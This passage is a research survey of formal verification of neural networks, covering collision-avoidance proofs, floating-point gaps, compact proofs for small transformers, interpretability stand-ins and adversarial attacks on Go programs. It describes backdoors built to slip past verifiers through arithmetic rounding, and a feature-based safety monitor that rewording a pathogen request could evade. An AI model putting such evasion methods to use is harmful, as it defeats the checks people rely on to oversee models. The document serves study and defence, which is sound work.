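Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast aircraft only. They succeeded when the aircraft's own speed was 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, with rounding to a finer grid. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a large server. These speeds are about 680 to 820 miles per hour, faster than airliners cruise. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found collisions again. The only other proof they report is for the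 single pair of speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used, and it took 61 seconds.

Even these proofs have a gap, because the analysis checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the collision zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that a standard technique, which slightly enlarges the sets, would extend the method to continuous time.

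None of these collisions contradicts what Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. Property 3, for example, still holds, but its declared domain covers only single runs, and the collisions arose over dozens. The results also concern an early prototype of the networks, so they do not show that later versions of ACAS Xu have the same faults.

### How much simulation would have found

Bak and Tran also simulated 1.5 million random encounters, the number the developers had used, and repeated this 100 times for each of the two altitude cases. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million contained 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When their altitudes were converging, the average was only 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million. At least 93 of those 100 batches must therefore have contained no collisions, so a tester with one of these batches would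 have no example to learn from.

The simulations also missed the less obvious failures. In the equal-altitude collisions they produced, the aircraft's own speed never exceeded 452 feet per second and the intruder's never fell below 928. The backward search found collisions at an own speed of 882 and at an intruder speed of 390. An engineer who had seen only the simulations might have concluded that the system was safe against slower intruders.

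### What closed-loop tools can handle now

Bak and Tran's method suits a system with few inputs and simple motion. More general tools track how a set of possible states changes over time, as Julian and Kochenderfer did, but without dividing the whole space into cells beforehand. At each step, they enclose the true set in a slightly larger shape that is easier to calculate with. The next step starts from this larger shape, so the excess can build up until the set includes states the real system would never reach.

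The ARCH workshop on verifying physical systems holds a yearly competition for such tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results for neural network controllers. Four tools attempted 12 sets of problems, and the networks had at most about a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The problems were the same as in 2025, and the tools could solve essentially the same ones, though one tool had become several times faster on some of them.

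One problem, much narrower than Bak and Tran's, involves a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The intruder's relative altitude starts within a range of four feet, the aircraft starts at one of four rates of descent, and the analysis covers only ten seconds. For a pilot who always chooses the middle permitted acceleration, the tools proved the two slower descents safe and found violations for the two faster ones. If the pilot always makes the worst choice, only the slowest descent is safe. The original problem lets the pilot choose differently every second, but none of the tools covered that case. Two of the three tools used on the problem needed custom code because they did not support switching between networks.

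Other results show how uneven the tools are:

- **Drone:** The task was to prove that a small drone would climb to a given height and stay there, over a period of five seconds. CORA needed 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking each of the six starting ranges by a factor of 100.
- **Spacecraft docking:** No tool could prove that a spacecraft would obey a speed limit for 40 seconds, although simulations suggested that it would. The limit depends on the distance to the other craft through a nonlinear formula, which the tools handle poorly.
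- **Robot navigation:** CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller that developers had trained in the usual way, but only 2.3 seconds for one they had trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.
- **Pendulum:** Three tools proved that a controller met its specification. A fourth, immrax, found that it failed. The first three modelled a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds, whereas immrax can only model one that acts continuously.

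The navigation result is encouraging because it suggests that developers can make a controller much easier to verify by training it differently. The pendulum result shows that a proof about a controller also depends on the controller's timing.

Another approach is to prove, from the equations of motion alone, which actions keep the aircraft safe indefinitely, and then check that the network always chooses one of them. This check again concerns only a single run of the network, so researchers don't have to follow the loop step by step. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses this approach for vertical collision avoidance. It can be more efficient than closed-loop analysis, and its guarantee has no time limit, but someone must first produce the proof about the motion.

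### The network as running code

A second gap lies between the mathematical network that most verifiers analyse and the running code, which rounds after each operation. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0 instead of the correct answer, 1, which the more accurate double precision gives. The order also matters, since 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 equals 1 in both formats. Units in a neural network often add hundreds of numbers, and the order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

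Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these small differences can make a verifier's claims false. They took images for which the verifier MIPVerify had proved that no slight change would alter the network's answer. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove this, found the altered version that came closest to changing the answer, and then adjusted its pixels by tiny random amounts. They tried this on 64 images, with five ways of running the same calculations, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found an altered image that changed the network's answer, which the verifier had ruled out. Successes ranged from 8 to 32 out of 64 across the five ways.

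Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and built networks to exploit the difference. They hid sums like the ones above inside a network that reads handwritten digits, so that it worked well on some computer set-ups and badly on others. On one graphics processor, a version of the network read 98.11 percent of the digits correctly when it processed ten images at a time, but only 0.11 percent one by one.

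Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers that researchers had considered sound. All eight missed a backdoor that depended on the number format and another that depended on an unusual order of addition. The second backdoor did not activate on any of the set-ups they tried, but the rules of computer arithmetic allow it to. The eight included β-CROWN, which the winner of the 2025 competition builds on. These verifiers can be sound for the ideal network and still be wrong about the program that runs.

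How much this matters depends on who supplies the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a tool that certifies that small changes to an image will not alter a network's answer, but assumes exact arithmetic. For three normally trained networks, a search found no false certificates for ordinary test images at the usual sizes of change. Murray then added a million to every unit in one layer of a digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. But the rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates became false. Similar changes to the other two networks produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

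Several methods avoid the problem, each under certain conditions:

| Method | How it deals with rounding | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Murray's certifier | Calculates the largest possible rounding error and demands a correspondingly larger safety margin | Standard rounding and simple units such as ReLU |
| Bound propagation that copies the deployed calculation | Rounds in the same way and adds in the same order as the real program | A program that always uses the same known order |
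| Networks with suitably coarse or whole-number arithmetic | Removes the rounding errors, or keeps them within known limits | A network designed for this arithmetic |
| Enumeration | Runs the real program on every input | Few inputs, and the same set-up as in use |

Murray proved the theory behind the first method in a proof assistant, but the program that applies it is not verified. With the extra margin, the method lost few certificates on most of the networks. ERAN is the only other public tool Murray knows of that accounts for rounding in networks of this size. In single precision, its fastest method could certify almost nothing on four of the five image networks in the comparison. ERAN also includes several of the verifiers that missed the backdoors.

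Bak and Tran's search belongs partly in the last row. It runs the networks instead of analysing their internal calculations, so rounding inside the networks does not make its results wrong. But the geometric calculations around the networks still use ordinary computer arithmetic, which also rounds.

Enumeration is the simplest of these methods, but its guarantee depends on how the network is run. Jia and Rinard processed many grid points at once to save time, whereas a collision-avoidance system in flight would probably process one situation at a time. The digit classifier shows that this difference alone can change a network's answers, so a strict guarantee would require engineers to repeat the enumeration one point at a time.

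## Small transformers checked on every input

Researchers can also check a transformer on every input if its task is small enough, such as picking the largest of four numbers, but this is not feasible for a real language model. Gross and colleagues therefore used the four-number task to test whether understanding how a transformer computes its answers, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, lets people prove something about it with much less computation than checking every input.

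### How the models find the largest number

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Attention heads then move information between positions. A head scores the positions it can read from, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. The usual formula for the weights is softmax:

weight of position j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^score over all positions)

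Raising a score by 1 therefore multiplies that position's weight, relative to the others, by about 2.7. Most transformers also contain MLP layers, which process each position's vector separately with units similar to the ReLUs in ACAS Xu. Finally, the model gives every token in its vocabulary an output score and answers with the highest-scoring token.

The models in this experiment had one attention head, no MLP layers and vectors of 32 numbers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points. On average, the models identified the largest number in 99.92 percent of sequences.

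All the models learned essentially the same method. The attention head gives larger numbers higher scores and copies whatever gets the most weight. When a number goes up by 1, its score rises by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 49, 49, 50, 49, the 50 gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or about 53 percent of the weight, so it narrowly outweighs the three 49s combined. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The last number can also affect the output directly, bypassing the head, but only slightly.

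### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

Each proof has two parts. One is a program that reads a model's weights and calculates a lower bound on its accuracy. The other is a mathematical argument that the program's result is valid for every model of this type. If the researchers have misunderstood how the model works, the bound may be too low to be useful, but it will still be true.

The brute-force proof is plain input enumeration, which gives the exact accuracy.

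The second proof, which Gross and colleagues call cubic, relies on attention taking an average. Take the sequence 10, 30, 50, 20. The program checks versions in which the numbers other than the 50 and the final 20 are all 10s or all 30s. If the model answers all of these correctly, it must also answer the original correctly, because a mixture of 10s and 30s cannot pull the average further from the right answer than the worse of the two can alone. The program therefore needs to consider only sequences with at most three different numbers, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. To save more work, the program assumes the least favourable order of the numbers.

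A third group of proofs, called sub-cubic, avoids checking every combination of three numbers. These proofs group all numbers well below the largest and assume that the group includes its worst-case member. Some also replace the full table of attention scores with its main pattern, in which scores rise with the size of the number. This pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest.

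| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47, about 140 trillion | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2^25, about 34 million | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic, one of the best | 2^21, about 2 million | 0.70 |

The models are equally accurate in all three rows, and only the accuracy that the proof can guarantee changes. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. But cutting the operations by a further factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points.

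Two parts of the model often depend on the same number in the sequence. If a program finds the worst case for each part separately, the two worst cases may require that number to have different values. Simple bound propagation is imprecise for the same reason. Gross and colleagues reduced the problem by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part into the other. Without this step, the proven accuracy was only 0.35.

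These claims are also weaker than those about ACAS Xu, which had to hold for every input in a box. A bound of 0.953 allows errors on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. This may be acceptable for a measure of average performance, but not for a rule that a system must never break.

### Why unexplained noise is so costly

A simple description of a network is never quite exact. The remainder after subtracting the main pattern is usually small and looks random, so researchers call it noise. Experiments can show that the noise does little harm on average, but a proof has to cover the worst case. Unless someone knows how the pieces of noise are related, that means assuming their effects all add up in the same direction.

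Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They will mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.1, but a proof based only on their size has to allow for a total of 1. In the four-number models, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Replacing the finished product with its main pattern causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would be faster, but the worst-case error is then orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guarantees almost nothing. When Gross and colleagues used only a standard matrix method to bound the noise in the direct path from the last number to the output, the proven accuracy fell from 0.633 to 0.0000034.

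Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up to this work, gives the general rule. If ε_l is the largest possible error after layer l, and K_l is the most by which that layer can magnify a difference, then

ε_l ≤ K_l × ε_(l−1) + the new error from layer l

If each of 12 layers could double an error, an error at the start could grow 4,096-fold. Real networks may dampen most errors, but a proof can use this only if someone can show why it happens. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists. They suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of typical behaviour, which would mean giving up the worst-case guarantee.

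### Proofs as a test of explanations

Interpretability researchers often disagree about what a network is doing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a second use for compact proofs, which is to score an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. A good explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied this test to small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had explained these networks in different ways, but neither explanation gave a useful bound. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. Their explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy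 for 45 percent of the networks. The speed-up is modest, but the test separates better explanations from worse ones and shows which networks an explanation fails to fit.

MLP layers are a harder test, because each unit can be active or inactive. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had described what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how the layer gets from one to the other. Yip and colleagues found that its units approximate this integral:

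∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

Here c is a possible answer and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct remainder, so the integral favours the right answer. Each unit contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, so the layer's sum approximates the integral. This let Yip and colleagues bound the difference between the two without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of parameters, which is about as fast as possible, since any proof requires reading the weights at least once.

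People devised each of these proofs by hand for one kind of model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to automate the work with a crosscoder, an extra network that learns to describe a model's internal activity at many layers with one shared list of features. A general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof would apply to any model that has a crosscoder. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the recipe gave informative bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model.

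Much of the error comes from several features influencing the same unit. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30 percent of the total influence on a unit. A penalty during training raised this share to 60 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 80 percent with a 20 percent increase in the crosscoder's error. The penalty makes the proofs tighter, but they are still far from tight enough for the full model.

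### Building a circuit simple enough to verify

One can change a model until part of it is easy to verify, instead of explaining it as it is. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) did this with a model the size of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The prompt contained an opening single or double quotation mark, and the model had to choose the matching closing mark. Somani looked for a circuit, a small set of connected parts that can do the task when the rest of the model contributes nothing.

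An earlier test on a model with about 8,000 parameters had worked without major changes. At GPT-2's scale, the equations became intractable, mainly because attention multiplies variable quantities by each other. Somani made four changes:

- **Simpler functions.** Sparsemax replaced softmax, and LeakyReLU replaced the usual smooth function in the MLP layers. Both are made of straight-line pieces, which solvers handle well.
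- **No normalisation.** GPT-2 repeatedly rescales its vectors, which involves division and square roots. Somani removed all 25 of these steps during a further round of training.
- **Programs in place of attention.** Two attention heads became short programs that choose where to read from by looking only at which tokens are present and where.
- **Restricted training.** Somani then adjusted only the weights that carry information through these two heads, and froze everything else.

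In an earlier attempt, Somani retrained the whole model. It then answered every prompt correctly, but it still did so with both programs removed. The model already had another route that handled 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts without those heads, and retraining extended this route to the remaining 24. Somani therefore froze the other weights in the last step, so that training could not extend the route again.

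The changes made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text, as its loss, a measure of prediction error, shows:

| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.134 |
| With sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.197 |
| With normalisation also removed | 3.206 |
| With programs installed and adjusted | 3.241 |

Removing normalisation raised the loss by only 0.0087. All the changes together raised it by about 0.107, which corresponds to an 11 percent increase in perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between).

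The finished circuit has three connections. They run from the token vectors to the first MLP layer, from there to one program head, and from the head to the output scores. Somani proved four properties of it for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half with each type of quotation mark:

1. **Equivalence:** the circuit always chooses the same closing mark as a simple reference program.
2. **Invariance:** prompts that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task get the same answer.
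3. **Necessity:** removing any one of the three connections changes the answer for at least one prompt. In fact, each removal changed it for 640.
4. **Robustness:** the answer stays the same if every number in the circuit's final vector changes by up to 0.01.

The fourth property covers infinitely many vectors, but it needs only a short formula. Let m be the correct mark's lead over the other mark, and let w_i be the difference between the weights that the two marks give to the i-th number in the vector. Changing every number by up to ε can reduce the lead by at most ε × Σ|w_i|, so the answer is safe as long as

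ε < m / Σ|w_i|

The smallest value of the right-hand side for any prompt was 0.01515. Checking all four properties took 67 seconds. For a fixed prompt, the program's choice is known in advance and exact arithmetic shows which linear piece of each LeakyReLU applies, so no search is needed. Running the circuit on every prompt would have been enough to compare its answers with the reference program's.

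These proofs are precise but narrow. They compare the scores of only two tokens, so they do not rule out a third token, such as "the", scoring higher than both quotation marks. They also do not extend to other prompts, and a solver found a very short input outside the list on which the circuit fails. Most importantly, they concern a circuit that Somani built, not one that GPT-2 learned. The full altered model also gave the right mark for all 1,280 prompts, but Somani measured this rather than proving it, and the model still contains the old alternative route.

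A similar task, choosing between a closing square bracket and a closing curly one, shows why construction was necessary. Like choosing a quotation mark, it requires finding the opening symbol and copying its type. Somani first tried to find circuits for both tasks in the model without installing any programs, and tested each candidate once on new prompts. The first bracket circuit got 247 of 256 prompts right, and the second got 255 of 256. The third got all 512 right, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads. For quotation marks, a circuit with 17 connections missed one of 512 prompts.

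Since the two tasks need the same algorithm, Somani attributes the difference to how training happened to distribute the computation inside the model. Many heads each contribute a little to the bracket decision, and leaving some of them out can produce the wrong answer in close cases. Somani did not try to construct a bracket circuit like the one for quotation marks, so a small one may still be possible.

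### Circuits with guarantees over whole regions

Somani compared the circuit with its reference program at 1,280 separate points. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that behave like the full network throughout a continuous region around each image in a set. They join the network and a candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount. The search starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof succeeds.

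The tests used small image networks like those in the verification competition. When the search checked candidate circuits only on sampled inputs, 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the circuits it found stayed close to the network across the whole region, depending on the set of images. When the search used proofs, all the circuits stayed close, and they were only slightly larger. For one set, the average size rose from 16.5 to 19.2 parts. But the sampled search took less than a second, while the proofs took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit.

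Hadad and colleagues also show why it is hard to tell whether a circuit is as small as possible. If two parts cancel each other out, removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both does no harm. Testing one part at a time would wrongly suggest that both are necessary. Somani's necessity property has the same limitation, and Somani does not claim that the three-connection circuit is the smallest.

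Language models are harder to handle, so researchers have proved narrower things about them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same token when the input vectors change slightly. They tested models ranging from 1,218 parameters to GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million:

| Model and layer | Cases certified | Cases in which an attack found no change |
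|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 41.1% | 90.9% |

The true share of stable cases lies between the two columns, so the method is nearly exact in the first layer but quickly loses precision after that. Beyond the first layer, it relies on an error estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor, so those results are not strict proofs. Zhang and colleagues also allow only small changes, typically 3 to 7 percent as large as the smallest change that would turn one token into another, so the guarantees do not cover replacing even a single word.

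Even so, the method revealed a difference between two heads in GPT-2 small that ordinary inspection had missed. Earlier researchers had identified both heads as detecting repeated names. For small changes, Zhang and colleagues could certify one head's behaviour in all 60 test sentences, but the other's in only one.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a different weakness. Researchers usually find a circuit by running a search on a set of examples, and changing a few examples can produce a different circuit. Anani and colleagues repeat the search on many random subsets and keep only the parts that it selects consistently. Let p be the chance of leaving out each example and τ the share of searches that must agree about a part. The result then stays the same under any r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

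r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

For example, with p at 0.9 and τ at 0.95, r is 5. The guarantee is statistical because it comes from a limited number of random subsets, but the method works on large image networks and GPT-2 small. The method shows that a circuit does not depend on a few particular examples, but not that the circuit computes the right answer or matches the model on every input.

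### When the explanation does not fit the model

For larger models, researchers often train a stand-in network that imitates one layer using features with recognisable meanings, then study those features instead of the model's own parts. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines how far people can trust these stand-ins. In one example, the strongest features for a request about cultivating a pathogen concern pathogens, but after a small change of wording they concern workplace culture. A safety monitor that relied on these features would block the first version and allow the second.

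One study tested stand-ins for five families of language models with up to about two billion parameters, comparing the 20 strongest features before and after a change of wording. For one stand-in for GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym left only about 8 or 9 of the 20 in place in the worst layer, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about 2. Other stand-ins were more stable, but all of them changed considerably when the whole sentence was rephrased.

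The stand-ins are only partly responsible, because the models are also sensitive to wording. Replacing one word changed GPT-2's own next-token prediction in 21 percent of cases. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used a verifier to compute an upper bound on how far a stand-in's output can differ from that of the layer it imitates, over a region containing many variants of a sentence. The gap was substantial in every layer of GPT-2 and tended to grow in later ones. Training one stand-in with verification in mind reduced the bound by about 90 percent. Even then, they could prove survival under every change in the region for only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features.

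A crosscoder is also a stand-in for the model, so attempts to automate compact proofs have the same problem. A poor match cannot produce a false guarantee in these proofs, because any difference between the crosscoder and the model weakens the bound. A person or monitor that reads the features directly has no bound to warn them that the match is poor.

Ladner and Althoff's proofs cover one layer at a time. To cover a whole model, they would have to show that every possible output of one layer lies inside the region they verified for the next. They built those regions from sample inputs, and the region for GPT-2's sixth layer was still about five times too small.

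## Board games with exact rules but too many positions

Board games have the exact specifications that most language tasks lack. Their rules define every legal move and who wins, so there is almost no specification gap. A program that plays them can still be untrustworthy. A game is finite if it has a limited number of positions, but enumerable only if computers can examine enough of them to settle the question being asked. A player is verified only if someone has shown that it never makes a mistake. Go is finite but nowhere near enumerable, and a Go program far stronger than any human has lost repeatedly to opponents that amateurs can beat.

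### Working backward from checkmate

A chess endgame tablebase is a database that gives the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. Programmers build it backward from the end of the game, much as Bak and Tran searched backward from collisions:

1. List every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with each side to move. Mark a position as lost if the player to move is checkmated.
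2. Mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if the player has at least one legal move and every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win.

Chess tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, or about 424 trillion positions. Programmers build the tables with fewer pieces first because captures lead to those positions. A program that looks up its moves in the tables plays these positions perfectly. But each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly 100, and a game starts with 32 pieces. Estimates for all of chess run from 10^40 to 10^50 positions, so the tablebases cover less than one in 10^25.

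### Why checkers did not require every position

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, which would take 16 million years to examine at a million per second. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) nevertheless proved that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The computers used for the proof examined about 1.4 × 10^14 positions, or roughly one in 3.6 million.

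"Checkers Is Solved" first works backward to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. It then searches forward from the start until each line of play reaches this database. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so pieces disappear quickly and the forward search can stop early.

The forward search could also skip most moves. To prove that a player can avoid losing, it must consider every move the opponent might make, but only one good reply to each. Suppose there are always eight legal moves and the game lasts ten turns, five for each player. There are 8^10, or about a billion, possible games, but a proof for one player needs to follow only 8^5, or 32,768. This saving depends on trying the good replies first, though a wrong guess only makes the search longer and does not invalidate the proof.

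In the opening, for example, Black moves first and has seven options. For one of them, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that White has a reply that leads to a draw and that White's other six replies are no better. They did not have to find out whether those six would lose. For each of Black's other openings, they needed only one White reply that stops Black from winning. They had to analyse just 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

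The checkers proof is called a weak solution because it gives a strategy that secures the draw from the starting position. A strong solution would give the outcome of every position, as a tablebase does for the chess positions it covers. If the opponent blunders, the checkers proof may not contain a way to exploit the mistake.

The proof also has a large trusted base. Dozens of computers worked on it almost continuously from 1989. Schaeffer and colleagues checked the results for consistency, and other people independently verified some parts. Schaeffer's team also argued that an error 40 moves from the start would be extremely unlikely to change the final result, which is reassuring but is an argument about probability, not part of the proof.

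*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) used a similar approach to show that Othello is also a draw. An existing program, Edax, estimated the value of nearly three million positions from early in the game. Takizawa selected 2,587 that would together prove the draw if their estimates were right, and all of them were. Confirming this required exact solutions to 1.5 billion later positions and a search of about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total, out of roughly 10^28.

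Much of the computing time went into positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead. Takizawa could not skip them, because even a very one-sided estimate can be wrong.

| Game | Possible positions | What people have established |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | about 10^14 | The first player can force a win |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | Draw |
| Othello | about 10^28 | Draw |
| Chess | 10^40 to 10^50 | Complete results for up to seven pieces |
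| Go | about 10^172 | No exact result for the full-size board |

### A solved game and an unverified player

Solving a game does not verify the programs that play it. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained programs with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself with the help of search. They then compared each move with an exact solver's choices.

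In 60 games of Connect Four, the program chose a best move 79 percent of the time, and every game included at least one mistake. On average, the first mistake came around the second move. The solver ranks faster wins above slower ones, so some of these mistakes may not have changed the result. But in the game that Kong and colleagues examine most closely, the position changed repeatedly between winning, drawn and losing.

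They also added the solver's best moves to the training. In Connect Four this raised the score to 85 percent, but the program still played no perfect games. It worked better in Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing rectangular chunks from a grid and whoever has to take the last corner loses. On a 10 × 11 board, the number of perfect games rose from 0 to 60 out of 60. But when Kong and colleagues started the program from random positions, it found a winning move in only 29 of 35, so its perfect record from the normal start had not shown that it could play perfectly from other positions.

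### How weak opponents beat KataGo

Go has no solver to compare a player's moves with. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, which allows 3^361, or about 10^172, arrangements.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, also learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. With 4,096 "visits" per move, the Go researchers' measure of search, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

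Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Their attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the network's weights. An untrained attacker would have lost every game to the full-strength program, so training began against older, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones whenever the attacker was winning often enough.

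The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass. Under the computer scoring rules it used, KataGo could then lose a large territory because of a few stray enemy stones that human players would normally agree to remove. So even Go has a small specification gap. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

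Repeating the training against this patched version revealed a more serious weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97 percent of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72 percent of 50 games.

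Training this attacker took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo. It is a poor player, and human amateurs can beat it.

People can also copy the strategy. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

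Go players had been practising with KataGo and using it to analyse games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Their experiment shows how testing on a sample of games can miss weaknesses, because sensible opponents rarely steer a game towards the positions that expose them.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions involving rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the latest network, even at 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47 percent of its games at 4,096 visits.

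Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. They attacked newer KataGo networks that had gone through more than twice as much of this training. They put another version through nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups.

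New attackers beat all three defences. The table includes some further results from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work:

| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
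| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker, for example, almost stopped winning when its opponent searched more. But it had needed less than 5 percent of the computing that went into its opponent, and 512 visits is already enough for superhuman play.

All the attacks in the table use rings that differ in size, location and the stones inside. To a human player these differences are subtle and hardly affect how to defend, but the networks did not generalise well from one kind of ring to another. Another attacker found a different weakness in the December 2023 network and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits. It gets KataGo to give up two stones in a spot where the rule against repeating a position prevents KataGo from recapturing. The network's input includes the moves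 this rule forbids, yet KataGo still makes the mistake.

### Go programs in 2026

KataGo has since adopted transformer networks. AI Sensei, a service for analysing Go games, describes the new analysis as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This improvement is in ordinary play, so checking whether the ring weakness remains would require training new attackers against these networks. The earlier vision transformer is a reason not to assume that the weakness has gone. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still lists circular groups among the problems for Go programs.

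In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). This does not mean that people have caught up, because Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Shin won the second game by protecting his initial lead with careful, conventional play.

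By contrast, the expert on Wang's team used the ring attack to beat KataGo while giving it nine stones. In August, the Chinese champion Ke Jie also said that people can beat the best programs by "playing dumb" with chaotic moves, even after giving them nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His claim is anecdotal, but it fits the earlier experiments.

Even a 9 × 9 Go board allows up to 3^81, or about 4 × 10^38, arrangements, far more than Othello. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes new computer analysis of openings on this board. Most of the lines that the 2024 version rated as draws kept that rating, but the estimates for some other variations changed a great deal, whereas an exact solution would not change with more computing.

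### What a failed attack is worth

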